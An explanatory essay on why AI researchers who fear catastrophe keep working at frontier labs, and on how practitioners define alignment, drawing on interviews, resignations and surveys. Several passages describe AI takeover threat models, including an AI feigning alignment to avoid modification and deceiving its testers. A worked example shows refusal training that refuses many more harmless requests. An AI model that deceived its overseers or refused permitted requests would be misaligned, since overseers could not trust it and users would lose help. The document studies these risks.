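Carlsmith had spent years writing about AI risk, so his reasons may not be typical of his colleagues'. Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco journalist who describes her work as an "anthropology of disruption", asked frontier researchers about theirs, including friends, acquaintances and strangers. She asked each for an hour of their time, off the record, and raised broad questions about AI and how optimistic they were. She described the conversations to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, in an interview conducted by Qureshi, who dates it to 4 June 2026.

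Sun asked her interviewees what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost everyone said they had no idea and didn't expect many jobs to be left. She also told Qureshi that it was "not an uncommon belief" among researchers at these companies that AI had roughly a 10% chance of killing everybody. She said she probably wouldn't build a technology she thought was that dangerous, so she asked them why they did.

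Sun thought the most common answer among researchers was that AI would make the world better than ever if it went well. They talked about curing all diseases, making goods very cheap and freeing people from bad jobs. This differs from the argument in the six premises. It would justify building AI even if nobody else were going to, provided the benefits were large enough, and Carlsmith rejects it for the present. If Sun's impression is right, the most common reason for staying is hope for these benefits, and the inside-influence argument comes second.

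Sun also encountered a widespread belief that the path of technology is fixed and that somebody is bound to build AGI and then superintelligence. In her paraphrase, a worried person at Anthropic thinks that if the company left the race, OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on, so it is better to be involved and make a safer product. She says the same person may add that they might as well earn some money and have "a stake in the future".

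That wish for a stake comes from a fear of the "permanent underclass", people left with no economic power once AI does most work. Sun told Qureshi that most people treat the phrase as an edgy joke and don't believe it literally. She takes it seriously because young workers told her this fear was why they had applied to AI companies. A friend of hers, a doctoral student at Berkeley, said about half her cohort had decided to leave early for jobs at these companies.

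A smaller group would welcome AI successors, or at least wouldn't mind them. One man at a conference workshop told Sun he was worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running things after AGI. Another influential person said he was more interested in what AIs would do with one another in 1,000 years than in what happened to people next year. They have no gap between belief and practice to explain, because they don't regard the loss of human control as a catastrophe. Sun stressed that they were a minority and that she didn't think their view was common inside the companies.

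Sun has not published a protocol for this reporting. She hasn't said how many researchers she spoke to, how many refused, or how she decided which answers were common, and nobody else can read the conversations. *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (Sun, 2026) mentions more than 50 interviews over two and a half months for a *New York Times* essay on the same fears, but that figure includes economists and policy experts. Her friends are probably not a fair sample of the industry, but her promise not to quote them may have made them franker.

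### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

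Coxon also explained why he thought people who feared the technology kept building it. He said that many people at OpenAI hadn't really taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he said, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. In an interview for NPR's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), he compared this reasoning to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*. A company sees a rival carrying the ring, concludes that neither it nor politicians can stop the rival, and decides that it must take the ring itself and use it safely.

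Hours after the resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign himself, wrote that Coxon was right and that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* also reprints his follow-up, in which he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems start improving themselves.

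The two men seem to agree about the danger and the lack of a plan, so those views can't explain why one left and the other stayed, but their jobs may. Coxon's work, pretraining, makes models more capable. Hubinger runs a team he set up in 2024 to try to prove that Anthropic's safety methods fail, according to Exame's *Ele foi contratado para achar falhas no Claude* (2026). Premise 5, that the good outweighs the harm, is easier to believe about Hubinger's job than about Coxon's. This is an inference, because Hubinger doesn't say in his posts why he stays.

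They may also disagree about premise 1, that others will build superintelligence anyway. Coxon thought that pacing agreements between American companies had become more realistic, and he raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Anthropic's fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped to justify pushing ahead, but that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He objected to the race itself, so he is more like the engineer at the payday lender than someone who found a dangerous feature.

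The exchange gives some support to premise 4's claim that insiders can warn outsiders. Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, confirmed Coxon's main claim while still employed there. Marks, speaking personally, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. But the post by Coxon, who had left, got far more views. Axios put its views at over 115 million by the next day, while Hubinger's had over 10 million, according to a BBC figure quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Views don't measure whether anyone with power acted on either warning.

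Some outsiders doubted the messages. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked, but that some of it could be "PR and marketing" as both companies prepared to sell shares to the public. Saying that a company has no plan to stop its product killing everyone would be an odd way to promote it. The suspicion is also hard to apply to Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before he would have been entitled to them, although he still held shares in OpenAI.

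### Would others build it anyway?

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and critic of the industry, makes the most direct objection to premise 1, that nobody is about to build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he blames recent accidents on reckless experiments by companies pursuing something imaginary. If he is right, a worried employee isn't choosing between a careful builder and a careless one, and a company could give up the pursuit and make useful products. The reply is that the argument needs only a fair chance that superintelligence is possible. The argument's other requirements depend on how likely rivals are to build it.

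A rough calculation (not from any of these authors) shows how likely. Let $r$ be the chance of catastrophe if the careful company stays in the race, counting what its rivals do. If it drops out, let $q$ be the chance that others build superintelligence anyway, and $s$ the chance of catastrophe if they do. Assume there is no catastrophe if nobody builds it. Staying in is safer when

$$r < qs, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{r}{s}.$$

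If the risk is 10% with the careful company and 20% without it, staying is safer as long as others are more than 50% likely to go ahead. If the careful company only reduces the risk from 12% to 10%, that likelihood must exceed 83%. The smaller the difference the company makes, the more certain it must be that its rivals will go ahead. This may be one reason the belief that AI development will continue regardless matters so much to people in the industry.

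Critics add that the belief helps to make itself true. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race, and each values the outcomes like this (invented numbers):

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 6 | 3 |

If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability $p$, slowing down is worth $10p$ to it and racing is worth $6p + 3(1-p)$. Slowing down is better when $p$ is above 3/7, or about 43%. Two companies that each put the chance at 30% will both race, and each will take the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. With the same preferences, they will both slow down if each puts the chance at 60%.

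Carlsmith answers that some companies in the race profess beliefs and intentions that suggest they would go ahead whatever anyone else did, so a good example wouldn't stop them. In the table, such a company would value racing alone at, say, 12 instead of 6, which would make racing better for it whatever it expected its rival to do. Carlsmith wants coordination and enforcement strong enough to stop everybody, and he thinks that in a wiser world nobody would allow any company, including Anthropic, to develop superintelligence with present knowledge.

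Whether rivals are really like that is partly a factual question, and some evidence from 2026 goes against the pessimists. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Nolan adds that Pachocki favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI staff who justify their work by pointing to the other company should take this evidence seriously.

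It is much weaker evidence about governments. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Sun spent two weeks in China talking to people inside and outside the AI industry and found much the same belief that technology has a set direction and the only choice is to go along with it. So people in both countries may be racing partly because each expects the other to, but neither country can safely test this alone.

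Premise 1 is also hard to reconcile with premise 4, because a few careful employees can't change the path of technology if it is fixed. People who hold both beliefs usually mean that somebody will certainly build AI but that how they build it is open. Sun argues that even this gives too little weight to individuals. DeepMind was running out of money in its early days until an investor, Luke Nosek, backed it because he personally believed AGI was possible. A different investor might have let it fail.

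### Do careful insiders do more good than harm?

The second group of objections is to premise 5, that the good an insider does outweighs the harm. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, posted on a forum where many AI safety researchers write, Remmelt Ellen (2024) argued that safety work at these companies helps to make their models more capable and to give the companies better reputations than they deserve.

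The first of these effects is hard to deny. Safety researchers did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The technique helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. Ellen adds that someone who studies a dangerous capability inside a company may give colleagues the idea of building it. Sun, who is more hopeful about technical safety work, said that companies support it partly because an unaligned model is hard to sell. That helps safety researchers get money and attention, but it also means their successes speed up product development.

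Defenders can reply that the research should be compared with no safety research at all. If a company will release a more capable model anyway, a method that makes it safer may be worth having even if the company also earns more. This reply again depends on premise 1. It works only if the company would have released the model without the method.

Ellen complains that visible safety teams give companies a reputation that helps them recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers. Sun thinks executives sometimes feign concern about safety because the researchers they need care about it. Someone who joins a company because of its safety team may therefore strengthen it in ways unrelated to safety. Carlsmith accepts that people may take his choice as a stronger endorsement than he intends. He wrote his essay partly to limit this, and it lists his disagreements with Anthropic.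 But many more people know of a company's reputation for caring about safety than read long essays about AI risk.

Some commenters on Ellen's post defended inside work more boldly. One argued that if a careful person refuses a job, the company will hire somebody about as skilled who cares less about safety, so the refusal achieves little. The commenter thought this might justify jobs that make models more capable as well as safety jobs. An engineer who worries about extinction is harder to dismiss than a safety specialist, and beliefs spread between people who work together. Benjamin, a staff member of 80,000 Hours, also disagreed with Ellen and said that even jobs outside safety could be the best career step for some people.

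This defence depends on the company being able to replace the careful person with someone equally skilled. For many jobs it probably can. But Sun mentions pay packages of $100 million for researchers whom rival companies want to poach, and companies would hardly pay that much for people they could easily replace. If a researcher is that scarce, refusing the job would slow the company down. The defence is therefore weaker for people who are better at making models more capable.

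Mikhail Samin, another forum critic, says in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that dozens of people improve Anthropic's models because they think the world is better off with Anthropic at the front, although they wouldn't do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He thinks they are wrong. He allows that some of Anthropic's safety research is very useful, but would still tell people not to work there. Ellen makes the related point that staff at every leading company can use the argument about less careful rivals, though they can't all be working for the most careful one.

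Critics also doubt premise 4, that insiders can change what their companies do. Ellen expects competitive pressure to prevail, and notes that managers can tell a safety researcher to work on something else or leave. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is" to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation (Gizmodo). Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith was wary of expecting the company to do the right thing when that would badly damage its business. Sun gives an example of values affecting sales, in which Anthropic refused to sell to Chinese companies although it could have made money by doing so. But she attributes that choice to the beliefs of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a new employee has far less say.

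Ellen and the commenter also disagreed about when an insider should raise the alarm. Ellen asked why nobody had blown the whistle if so many worried people were already inside. The commenter replied that there was nothing to reveal, because everyone knew the companies were trying to build AGI, and that the time to speak up would come when a company was close to succeeding. Ellen answered that waiting until then would leave almost no margin for safety, and that people could already expose harms such as the use of copyrighted or illegal data. The commenter's plan requires employees to recognise the moment, have access to the evidence and still be willing to lose their jobs. Coxon's resignation, which came later, did not depend on revealing a secret.

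Premise 6, that the person couldn't do more good elsewhere, gets less attention than it should. Carlsmith says much of his uncertainty is about this premise, but doesn't give details. Sun fears that companies are drawing people away from universities, policy work and journalism, where they can criticise the industry with more credibility than its employees can. One person's move may make little difference, but if hundreds of careful people each reason this way, few will be left outside to receive and act on insiders' warnings. Carlsmith acknowledges that Anthropic employs too large a share of the safety community, but he joined because he thought this particular job there suited him best.

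### What money does to the argument

Frontier companies pay partly in shares or the right to them, so an employee who persuades the company to abandon a dangerous model may lose a lot of money. This financial incentive to accept the argument doesn't show that any of its premises is false, but it gives outsiders a reason to distrust an employee's judgement on premises 5 and 6. Nobody can check those premises, and the employee's own judgement is most of the evidence for them.

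One reader of Carlsmith's essay asked why someone whose job might involve judging whether Claude was safe would accept shares that would lose value if he decided it wasn't. An Anthropic employee replied that they had often argued for commercially costly things without thinking about their shares. Someone else pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed, but thought other things influenced their judgement much more, such as the opinions of their friends and colleagues and having a secure, high-status job.

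If so, giving up the shares would remove only a small part of the bias. Carlsmith called the conflict of interest real and decided to accept the equity for the time being, with the option of giving it up later. He mentioned the money he could donate, his own freedom and his family. He had arranged in advance that he could write publicly about AI without Anthropic's approval, except about his work there, and said he would treat losing that ability as a strong reason to leave.

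Marks's impression was that Anthropic's more senior employees are more worried. Senior people usually hold the most equity, so if he is right, their equity hasn't stopped them from believing in the danger, though it could still have affected what they think they should do about it. Coxon's case can't settle this, since he gave up his shares in one company and kept those in another.

### Why the belief and the job can be consistent

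Someone can believe that AI may kill everyone and still work on it without contradiction, unless they also believe that leaving would reduce the danger or that nobody should take part in such work whatever the consequences. Similarly, a safety inspector who thinks a reactor has a one in ten chance of melting down doesn't contradict herself by going to work. People who do pretraining have more to explain than people who work on safety, as an engineer increasing the reactor's output would have more to explain than the inspector.

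Hubinger's estimate and his job are consistent with each other, but they would be consistent even if all his premises were wrong. The useful test is whether people also do the other things their argument implies. Someone who keeps building only because rivals won't stop should want rules that would stop everyone. Carlsmith supports such rules in principle. When a reader pointed out that he hadn't signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, he replied that he was still thinking about its condition that the ban be lifted only with strong public support, and that he might yet sign.

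Companies can fail the same test. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of publicly calling for one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals to require outside audits. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require. A company might have good objections to a particular bill, but if it opposes every rule that would also bind its competitors, it can't keep citing them as its reason for racing.

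Another test is to ask people in advance what would make them stop. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, answered this in an interview that a reader quoted to Carlsmith. He would not want to be involved with an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If it could do such harm and nobody knew whether it wanted to, he would ask what a pause would achieve, including whether other companies or governments would respond to it. In the second case, the decision depends on premise 1 again. Someone convinced that the others will never stop may keep working throughout that uncertain period, which could last until it is too late to stop.

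## Do practitioners mean the same thing by alignment?

Practitioners have different ideas of what misalignment looks like and what damage it would do. Two of Karnofsky's colleagues could therefore accept his rule about an AI that shows signs of wanting to do harm and still disagree about whether a particular system had shown those signs. The four explanations of why worried people keep building mostly leave out these differences and treat "the danger" as a single thing that people either see or don't see.

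Even definitions of alignment differ. *Alignment and safety challenges in a superintelligent AI landscape*, Jõemaa's master's thesis at the University of Tartu, quotes two. Yoshua Bengio, who helped to create deep learning, describes the alignment problem as a mismatch between what people would like a machine to do and what it is mathematically trying to do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell defines it as the challenge of making systems' values match those of humans. The AI that circled the boat-racing course collecting bonuses is a failure by Bengio's definition, though it is odd to say that it had the wrong values. A system that faithfully helps a malicious owner is not a failure by Bengio's definition, but it does seem to have the wrong values.

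### Seventeen experts, several disasters

Euan McLean conducted the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024. He chose interviewees for their seniority, their variety of opinions and backgrounds, and partly for how easily he could reach them. Three worked at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI and one, Evan Hubinger, at Anthropic. Hubinger confirmed Coxon's warning in 2026. The others included academics, a grant-maker, an organiser of the campaign to pause AI, and two researchers at FAR AI, the non-profit that paid for the project.

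McLean's list of interviewees includes nobody from Meta, Microsoft, xAI or any Chinese developer. He invited staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, but none was available, so nobody from MIRI could respond to the several interviewees who criticised it. One reader of *Big Picture AI Safety* objected that most of the 17 interviewees worked for frontier companies, the funder Open Philanthropy or its close allies, and thought such people were more optimistic than the rest of the field.

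After his questions about human-level AI and existential catastrophe, McLean asked interviewees to imagine that the safety community had prevented a catastrophe and to explain how. He also asked which research would reduce the risk most and what mistakes the community had made. He deliberately avoided the details of technical concepts and did not ask for a definition of alignment, so what interviewees meant by it has to be inferred from the disasters they feared and the remedies they proposed.

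The most common disaster scenario was AI takeover, the best-known version of existential risk. It combines the two arguments Gates put to researchers and adds that the AI may pretend to be aligned to avoid being modified before it seizes control. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports that seven of the 17 accepted this story to some degree and two explicitly rejected it, but gives no verdict for the other eight.

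Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI, defended the story against the objection that a program can't do much by itself. He thought an AI no smarter than he is could pose a serious risk if it ran as a thousand copies that never stopped working. He said the team behind Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably had no more than 100 people.

Alex Turner of Google DeepMind was one of the two who rejected it. He said the older arguments were based on the idea that AI would take every request literally, like a genie. In practice, someone can ask in a few words for a short script that prints a cute message at login, and the model usually does what they had in mind. If AI were like the genie, they would also have to specify the operating system, the memory limit and the number of lines. Turner still thought an AI takeover was possible, but only if a human asked for it. His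 example was North Korea telling a sophisticated AI to kill everyone in the United States.

The AI in Turner's example is perfectly aligned if alignment means doing what the user intends, but about as misaligned as a system can be if it means sharing human values. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about this AI, and on how terrible it would be, but disagree about whether alignment research would have prevented it.

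Other interviewees had quite different disasters in mind, and their remedies differed to match:

| Interviewee | How things go wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | A model deceives the people testing it | Methods for reading what happens inside a model |
| Nora Belrose, EleutherAI | A few people gain lasting control of wealth and power | Open-source AI that everyone can run |
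| Gillian Hadfield, University of Toronto | AIs in banks and courts don't follow social rules, and people stop trusting institutions | Training AIs to work out a society's rules |
| Holly Elmore, Pause AI | She had no favourite story, and thought it enough that nobody could rule disaster out | Public pressure, regulation and emergency powers to shut systems down |

Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and of locked-in inequality at around 5%. Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, imagined AIs running an economy that barely needed people, with humans ending up in something like a wildlife reserve the size of Australia. Four people thought any real catastrophe would be too complicated for a simple story, and McLean often had to press interviewees to describe anything concrete.

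Hadfield, a law professor, disagreed most directly about what alignment should aim at. She wanted AI to have *normative competence* rather than be a "good little obedient model". For example, signs telling people to wear masks stayed up long after the pandemic rules had lapsed, and most people knew to ignore them, except perhaps in a hospital. An AI that obeyed the signs would have misread the society around it. She thought many safety researchers treat human values as a fixed list that everyone could agree on, whereas social scientists think people continually create norms through their dealings with one another. If she is right, nobody can finish aligning a system before releasing it, because the rules will change afterwards.

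Eight people stressed technical solutions, seven wanted regulation (two others were unenthusiastic), and six wanted to spread safer habits among AI developers. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a neural network computes, was the most popular research direction, with six supporters and two opponents. Hubinger thought it essential because he saw no other reliable way to rule out deception. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy preferred to put more effort into testing models' outward behaviour. She guessed that such tests could get "up to 85%" of the way, and doubted there was time to wait for breakthroughs in interpretability. Neither approach would do much about Belrose's worry, because a small elite could own a model that passes every test.

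Interviewees also disagreed about the movement's mistakes. Nine thought it relied too heavily on abstract theory, and eight found it too insular. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, though concern about safety had played some part in founding all three. Three thought that campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and one supported it. A reader noticed that some complaints were that the field is too theoretical, too extreme and too keen on a pause, while others were that it is not independent enough of the companies or involved enough in policy. The reader guessed that many of the interviewees were complaining about each other.

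### What alignment researchers think their colleagues believe

AE Studio, a technology firm that does its own alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in early 2024 (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Respondents rated statements such as "I think that alignment research is on track to solve alignment" on a five-point scale. Unusually, they later also rated what they thought the community as a whole believed. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how well the researchers know one another's opinions.

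AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting *Survey for alignment researchers!* on LessWrong, an online forum popular with safety researchers, so respondents largely selected themselves. The firm promised anonymity and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had spent two or more years in the field, although 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Those who named their employer included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but nobody from Google DeepMind. Neither the survey nor McLean's interviews list anyone from Microsoft, xAI or a Chinese developer.

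Most respondents did not think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI arrived, or that existing research covered the plausible approaches well. Yet they were more hopeful about making significant progress in that time than they expected their colleagues to be. Their doubts suggest that most of them took alignment to mean something other than getting chatbots to do what people ask. Otherwise, many would presumably have agreed with Turner that the models were already good at it.

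Berg and colleagues say that the doubts strengthen the case for "neglected approaches", which their firm, AE Studio, pursues. The firm's promotional text later reported that fewer than one in ten "top alignment researchers" thought today's methods would solve the core problem before AGI, and presented its research programme as the response. It called the respondents "top" although most had less than two years' experience. The doubts would equally support putting more people on the existing approaches or allowing more time for them, and more than 60% of respondents wanted to pause or dramatically slow AI development.

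Respondents also tended to disagree that nobody should do alignment research that might also advance capabilities (make AI systems more powerful). They tended to reject the claim that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals, too, but expected the community to see them as incompatible. Berg and colleagues think respondents believed capabilities were advancing so fast that alignment research would add little to the pace. Cotra gave McLean a different reason, which is that research that greatly improves people's understanding and control of AI is worth doing even if it speeds up progress. Respondents might also have thought that the same work often does both, and their ratings on a five-point scale don't show which reason they had.

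Researchers also misjudged how soon their colleagues expect AGI. Most did not actively expect it within five years, but they thought that most of the community did. This may be because people take their idea of the community from a few prominent writers. Four of McLean's interviewees complained that many people in the field defer to such figures, and one suspected that people often do so without noticing. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* also covers about 250 effective altruists, who misjudged their community too. They predicted that it would rate AI risk and other existential risks as the most promising causes, but on average they preferred global health and animal welfare.

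Alignment researchers correctly predicted which kinds of research their colleagues found promising, with tests of models and interpretability ranked highest and theoretical work lowest. So they seem to know fairly well what their colleagues like to work on, and less well what those colleagues believe about it. They may also disagree about the goal. Women in the sample were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as control rather than coexistence, but men outnumbered them by about nine to one, so this comparison depends on the answers of about a dozen women.

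### Preventing catastrophe or preventing harm

Some practitioners use "alignment" and "AI safety" almost interchangeably, though they differ. A system that does what its user wants can still cause harm, and a misaligned chatbot that flatters people may cause very little harm. Arguments over "safety" are about which harms matter to the field, and those judgments affect which kinds of misalignment researchers study.

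Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) write in *What Is AI Safety?* that many people in the field would define AI safety as preventing harm from AI, but often use the term to mean preventing catastrophes caused by future systems. The AI Alignment Forum, a website for the field, states that it exists mainly because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. Ahmed and colleagues' ethnography likewise describes safety practitioners as people who want to prevent catastrophic long-term events. Under this narrower usage, work on biased hiring software, privacy or misinformation is at the edge of the field or outside it.

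Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the broad meaning, which counts a project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or deploying AI. They argue that a field's boundary affects what its members read, whom they work with, what gets funded and which experts politicians consult. They also think the broad meaning explains why research on hateful output and research on power-seeking belong together, since both involve finding out how a model behaves and changing it. Gleave made a similar point to McLean. He called preventing toxic output "a great benchmark" for aligning a language model, and said that people worried about ethics and people worried about extinction usually want the same tests and independent audits.

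Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the worry that the broad definition includes everything. They argue that it leaves out a good deal, such as whether a company's power over people is legitimate, what justice the victims of an AI system are owed, and how AI might help people flourish.

A better objection to the broad meaning is that a field covering both present harms and future catastrophes may gradually neglect the catastrophes, because only present harms are visible and have victims who can complain. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would answer that people should judge each project on its merits, and that the broad definition doesn't stop anyone from concluding that preventing extinction deserves most of the money. But projects are hard to compare when one prevents a measurable harm and another lowers a probability that nobody can measure, and committees may well choose the first.

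Harding and Kirk-Giannini also criticise a definition that treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Safety engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely each is, and reduce the total risk. The definition covers tests of whether a model withstands attack, but excludes theoretical arguments such as instrumental convergence and proposals such as licensing the largest models. It would probably appeal to some of the nine people who told McLean the field had too much theory.

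### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Practitioners with the same training and vocabulary can still picture the problem differently. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Bojić (2025), in *Risk and Responsibility at the Frontier of AI*, analysed two long public interviews with each of them, using 48 codes grouped into seven themes. He found 28 passages about existential and long-term risk in Hinton's interviews and five in LeCun's. Hinton repeatedly put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 20%. Bengio spoke of extinction, or of AI replacing the human species, ten times.

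All three expect machines to become smarter than people, but they disagree about where a wish to dominate would come from. LeCun argues that domination requires hard-wired drives, which engineers can leave out, so alignment is an engineering task. Hinton says people need to find a way to keep AI systems from wanting to take over, which implies that the wish could arise without anyone building it in. The argument from instrumental incentives leads to the same conclusion.

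Jamie Bernardi, who ran training courses in AI safety, suggested to McLean that an AI might instead learn power-seeking from human writing. That would count against LeCun's view, because the drive would be in the training data whether or not any engineer chose it. It would also count against the view that any capable system with goals will seek power, since a system trained on different data might not. These claims are about how particular systems come to behave as they do, so experiments on those systems could help to decide between them.

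The three men's politics differ in the same way. Hinton and Bengio want strong global regulation, while LeCun wants open-source models because he fears that a few companies will control what everyone reads. Belrose also prefers open-source models, largely for the same reason.

The figures are less exact than they look. Bojić coded everything alone and describes no adjustment for interview length or the hosts' questions, so some of Hinton's 28 passages may be there because a host kept returning to extinction. Three famous men also can't represent a whole profession, but their reasons are still useful because each of them knows the others' arguments well.

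### One project under three descriptions

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to refuse requests for help with making a nerve agent. The team collects dangerous requests, along with harmless ones that sound similar, such as a farmer asking which pesticides are poisonous to people. It then uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters favour refusals of the dangerous requests and useful answers to the harmless ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that this method is useful because people find it easier to judge an answer than to write one. Testers then try to trick the model into answering the dangerous requests anyway, which is called *jailbreaking*.

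Say that a million requests include 100 dangerous ones and 10,000 harmless ones that sound dangerous:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests answered, out of 100 | 30 | 2 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 10,000 | 400 | 1,200 |

A safety researcher can describe this as successful alignment work, because the model gives 28 fewer dangerous answers. A product manager is likely to see a quality problem, because 800 more people with reasonable questions got no answer. If she sends the model back, the team must teach it to use context to tell a farmer from a poisoner, which also makes it more useful for other tasks. An engineer could reasonably describe that as capability work. The company may also release a more powerful model sooner because it trusts the refusals. All three descriptions are true, and the same person could give the first to a friend and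 the second to her manager.

Whether the project counts as alignment also depends on the definition. The user asking for the nerve agent wants an answer and the company wants a refusal, so the model can't do what both intend. Hubinger would ask why the model refuses. A model with its own goals that behaved well only because it was being tested would produce the same results, so they can't rule out the failure he fears most. Hadfield would presumably ask whether the model could cope if the rules about what is dangerous changed.

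Harding and Kirk-Giannini count a project as AI safety if it aims to reduce harm. Oddly, this means that if two teams trained identical models, one to prevent poisonings and the other to avoid bad headlines, only the first would be doing AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do allow work to have several purposes and belong to several fields, as most projects at companies probably do.

### What the four explanations assumed

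The claim that worry depends on knowing the arguments is harder to test when people mean different things by alignment. Gates's interviewees who had heard of "alignment" may have heard of different things, and Field's list of technical terms tests knowledge of only one tradition. The takeover argument is also only one reason for concern. Turner knows it thoroughly and rejects it, and Belrose gives it little weight but fears something else. Ignorance may still explain why practitioners who have never encountered any version of the problem are calm, but not why people who have spent years on it disagree. Anyone hoping to persuade those people would first need to know which disaster they find unlikely, and why.

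The explanation that developers place responsibility elsewhere works only if people agree on the harm. An engineer on the refusal project who says that takeover is another team's job may be avoiding the question. She may also think, with Turner, that human misuse is the real danger, in which case her own work addresses what worries her. Researchers can't code her remark properly without asking what she thinks could go wrong. A broad meaning of alignment also makes it easier to avoid responsibility. Someone who calls ordinary product improvements "alignment" can feel that she is dealing with the danger, which is close to the relabelling on Bandura's list of excuses.

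If companies limit what worried staff can do, the limits probably fall hardest on work that can be justified only as safety. A refusal project can get computing power because it also improves the product and clears the way for a launch. A search for hidden deception in a model that already behaves well offers no comparable benefit to the product. A company could therefore truthfully report a large alignment budget while people who share Hubinger's worry struggled to get resources. Counting alignment staff or spending wouldn't reveal this. An outsider would need to know how much of the work the company would still pay for if it did nothing for the product.

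The argument for working inside a frontier company is weaker when safety and capability work are mixed. It requires the good that a careful employee does to outweigh the harm of helping the company, which is easiest to judge when the two kinds of work are separate. In the refusal project they aren't, so the employee has to estimate how a single piece of work affects both safety and capabilities. Most of the researchers AE Studio surveyed accept such mixed work, but their acceptance doesn't show whether a given project does more good than harm.

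The argument also depends on which catastrophe the employee fears. A careful company at the front of the field may help to prevent a takeover by a carelessly built system. But Belrose fears that a small elite will control transformative AI, and a company that builds it safely and keeps it to itself could bring that about. Someone who shares her fear has little reason to join the most careful company, however sincere its staff are.

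## How many practitioners fear catastrophe?

Practitioners picture different disasters, so researchers studying their fears have to decide whether to ask about a specific one or let people name their own. Two recent teams chose differently and got very different results. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers what worried them most, and about 3% named existential risk. Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers about AI systems that can do AI research, and 20 of them considered this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

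### What thousands of researchers wrote

The UCL team ran its survey for a month from 20 June 2024. It invited people who had posted papers on a preprint site since 2020. Respondents included people who build models, scientists who use AI in other fields, and social scientists who study it. The 4,260 people whose answers the team analysed came from more than 90 countries, and about three-quarters said their job mostly involved AI.

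Most of the questions offered fixed answers, but one was open: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team tried sorting the 3,718 answers with software, found the result unhelpful, and coded them by hand. These are the eight most common worries, followed by the two closest to the subject of catastrophe:

| Worry | Share of answers | The kind of thing people wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Armed forces and greedy companies will use fairly stupid AI for their own benefit |
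| Misuse | 9.9% | A powerful tool may fall into the wrong hands |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | Fake videos will influence how people vote |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI may replace office workers entirely |
| Public understanding | 5.4% | People can't see that current AI is statistics and not intelligence |
| General effects on society | 5.2% | Societies will become more divided |
| Hype | 5.1% | People talk as if they lived in a science fiction film |
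| Bias | 4.5% | Old data will carry old discrimination forward |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | People will trust AI with big decisions without knowing whether it shares their interests |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | A rogue AI will take over and humans will die out |

About 126 people named existential risk. Karanam, who did most of the coding, says in the article for RAI UK that a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. That group had only about 20 more people.

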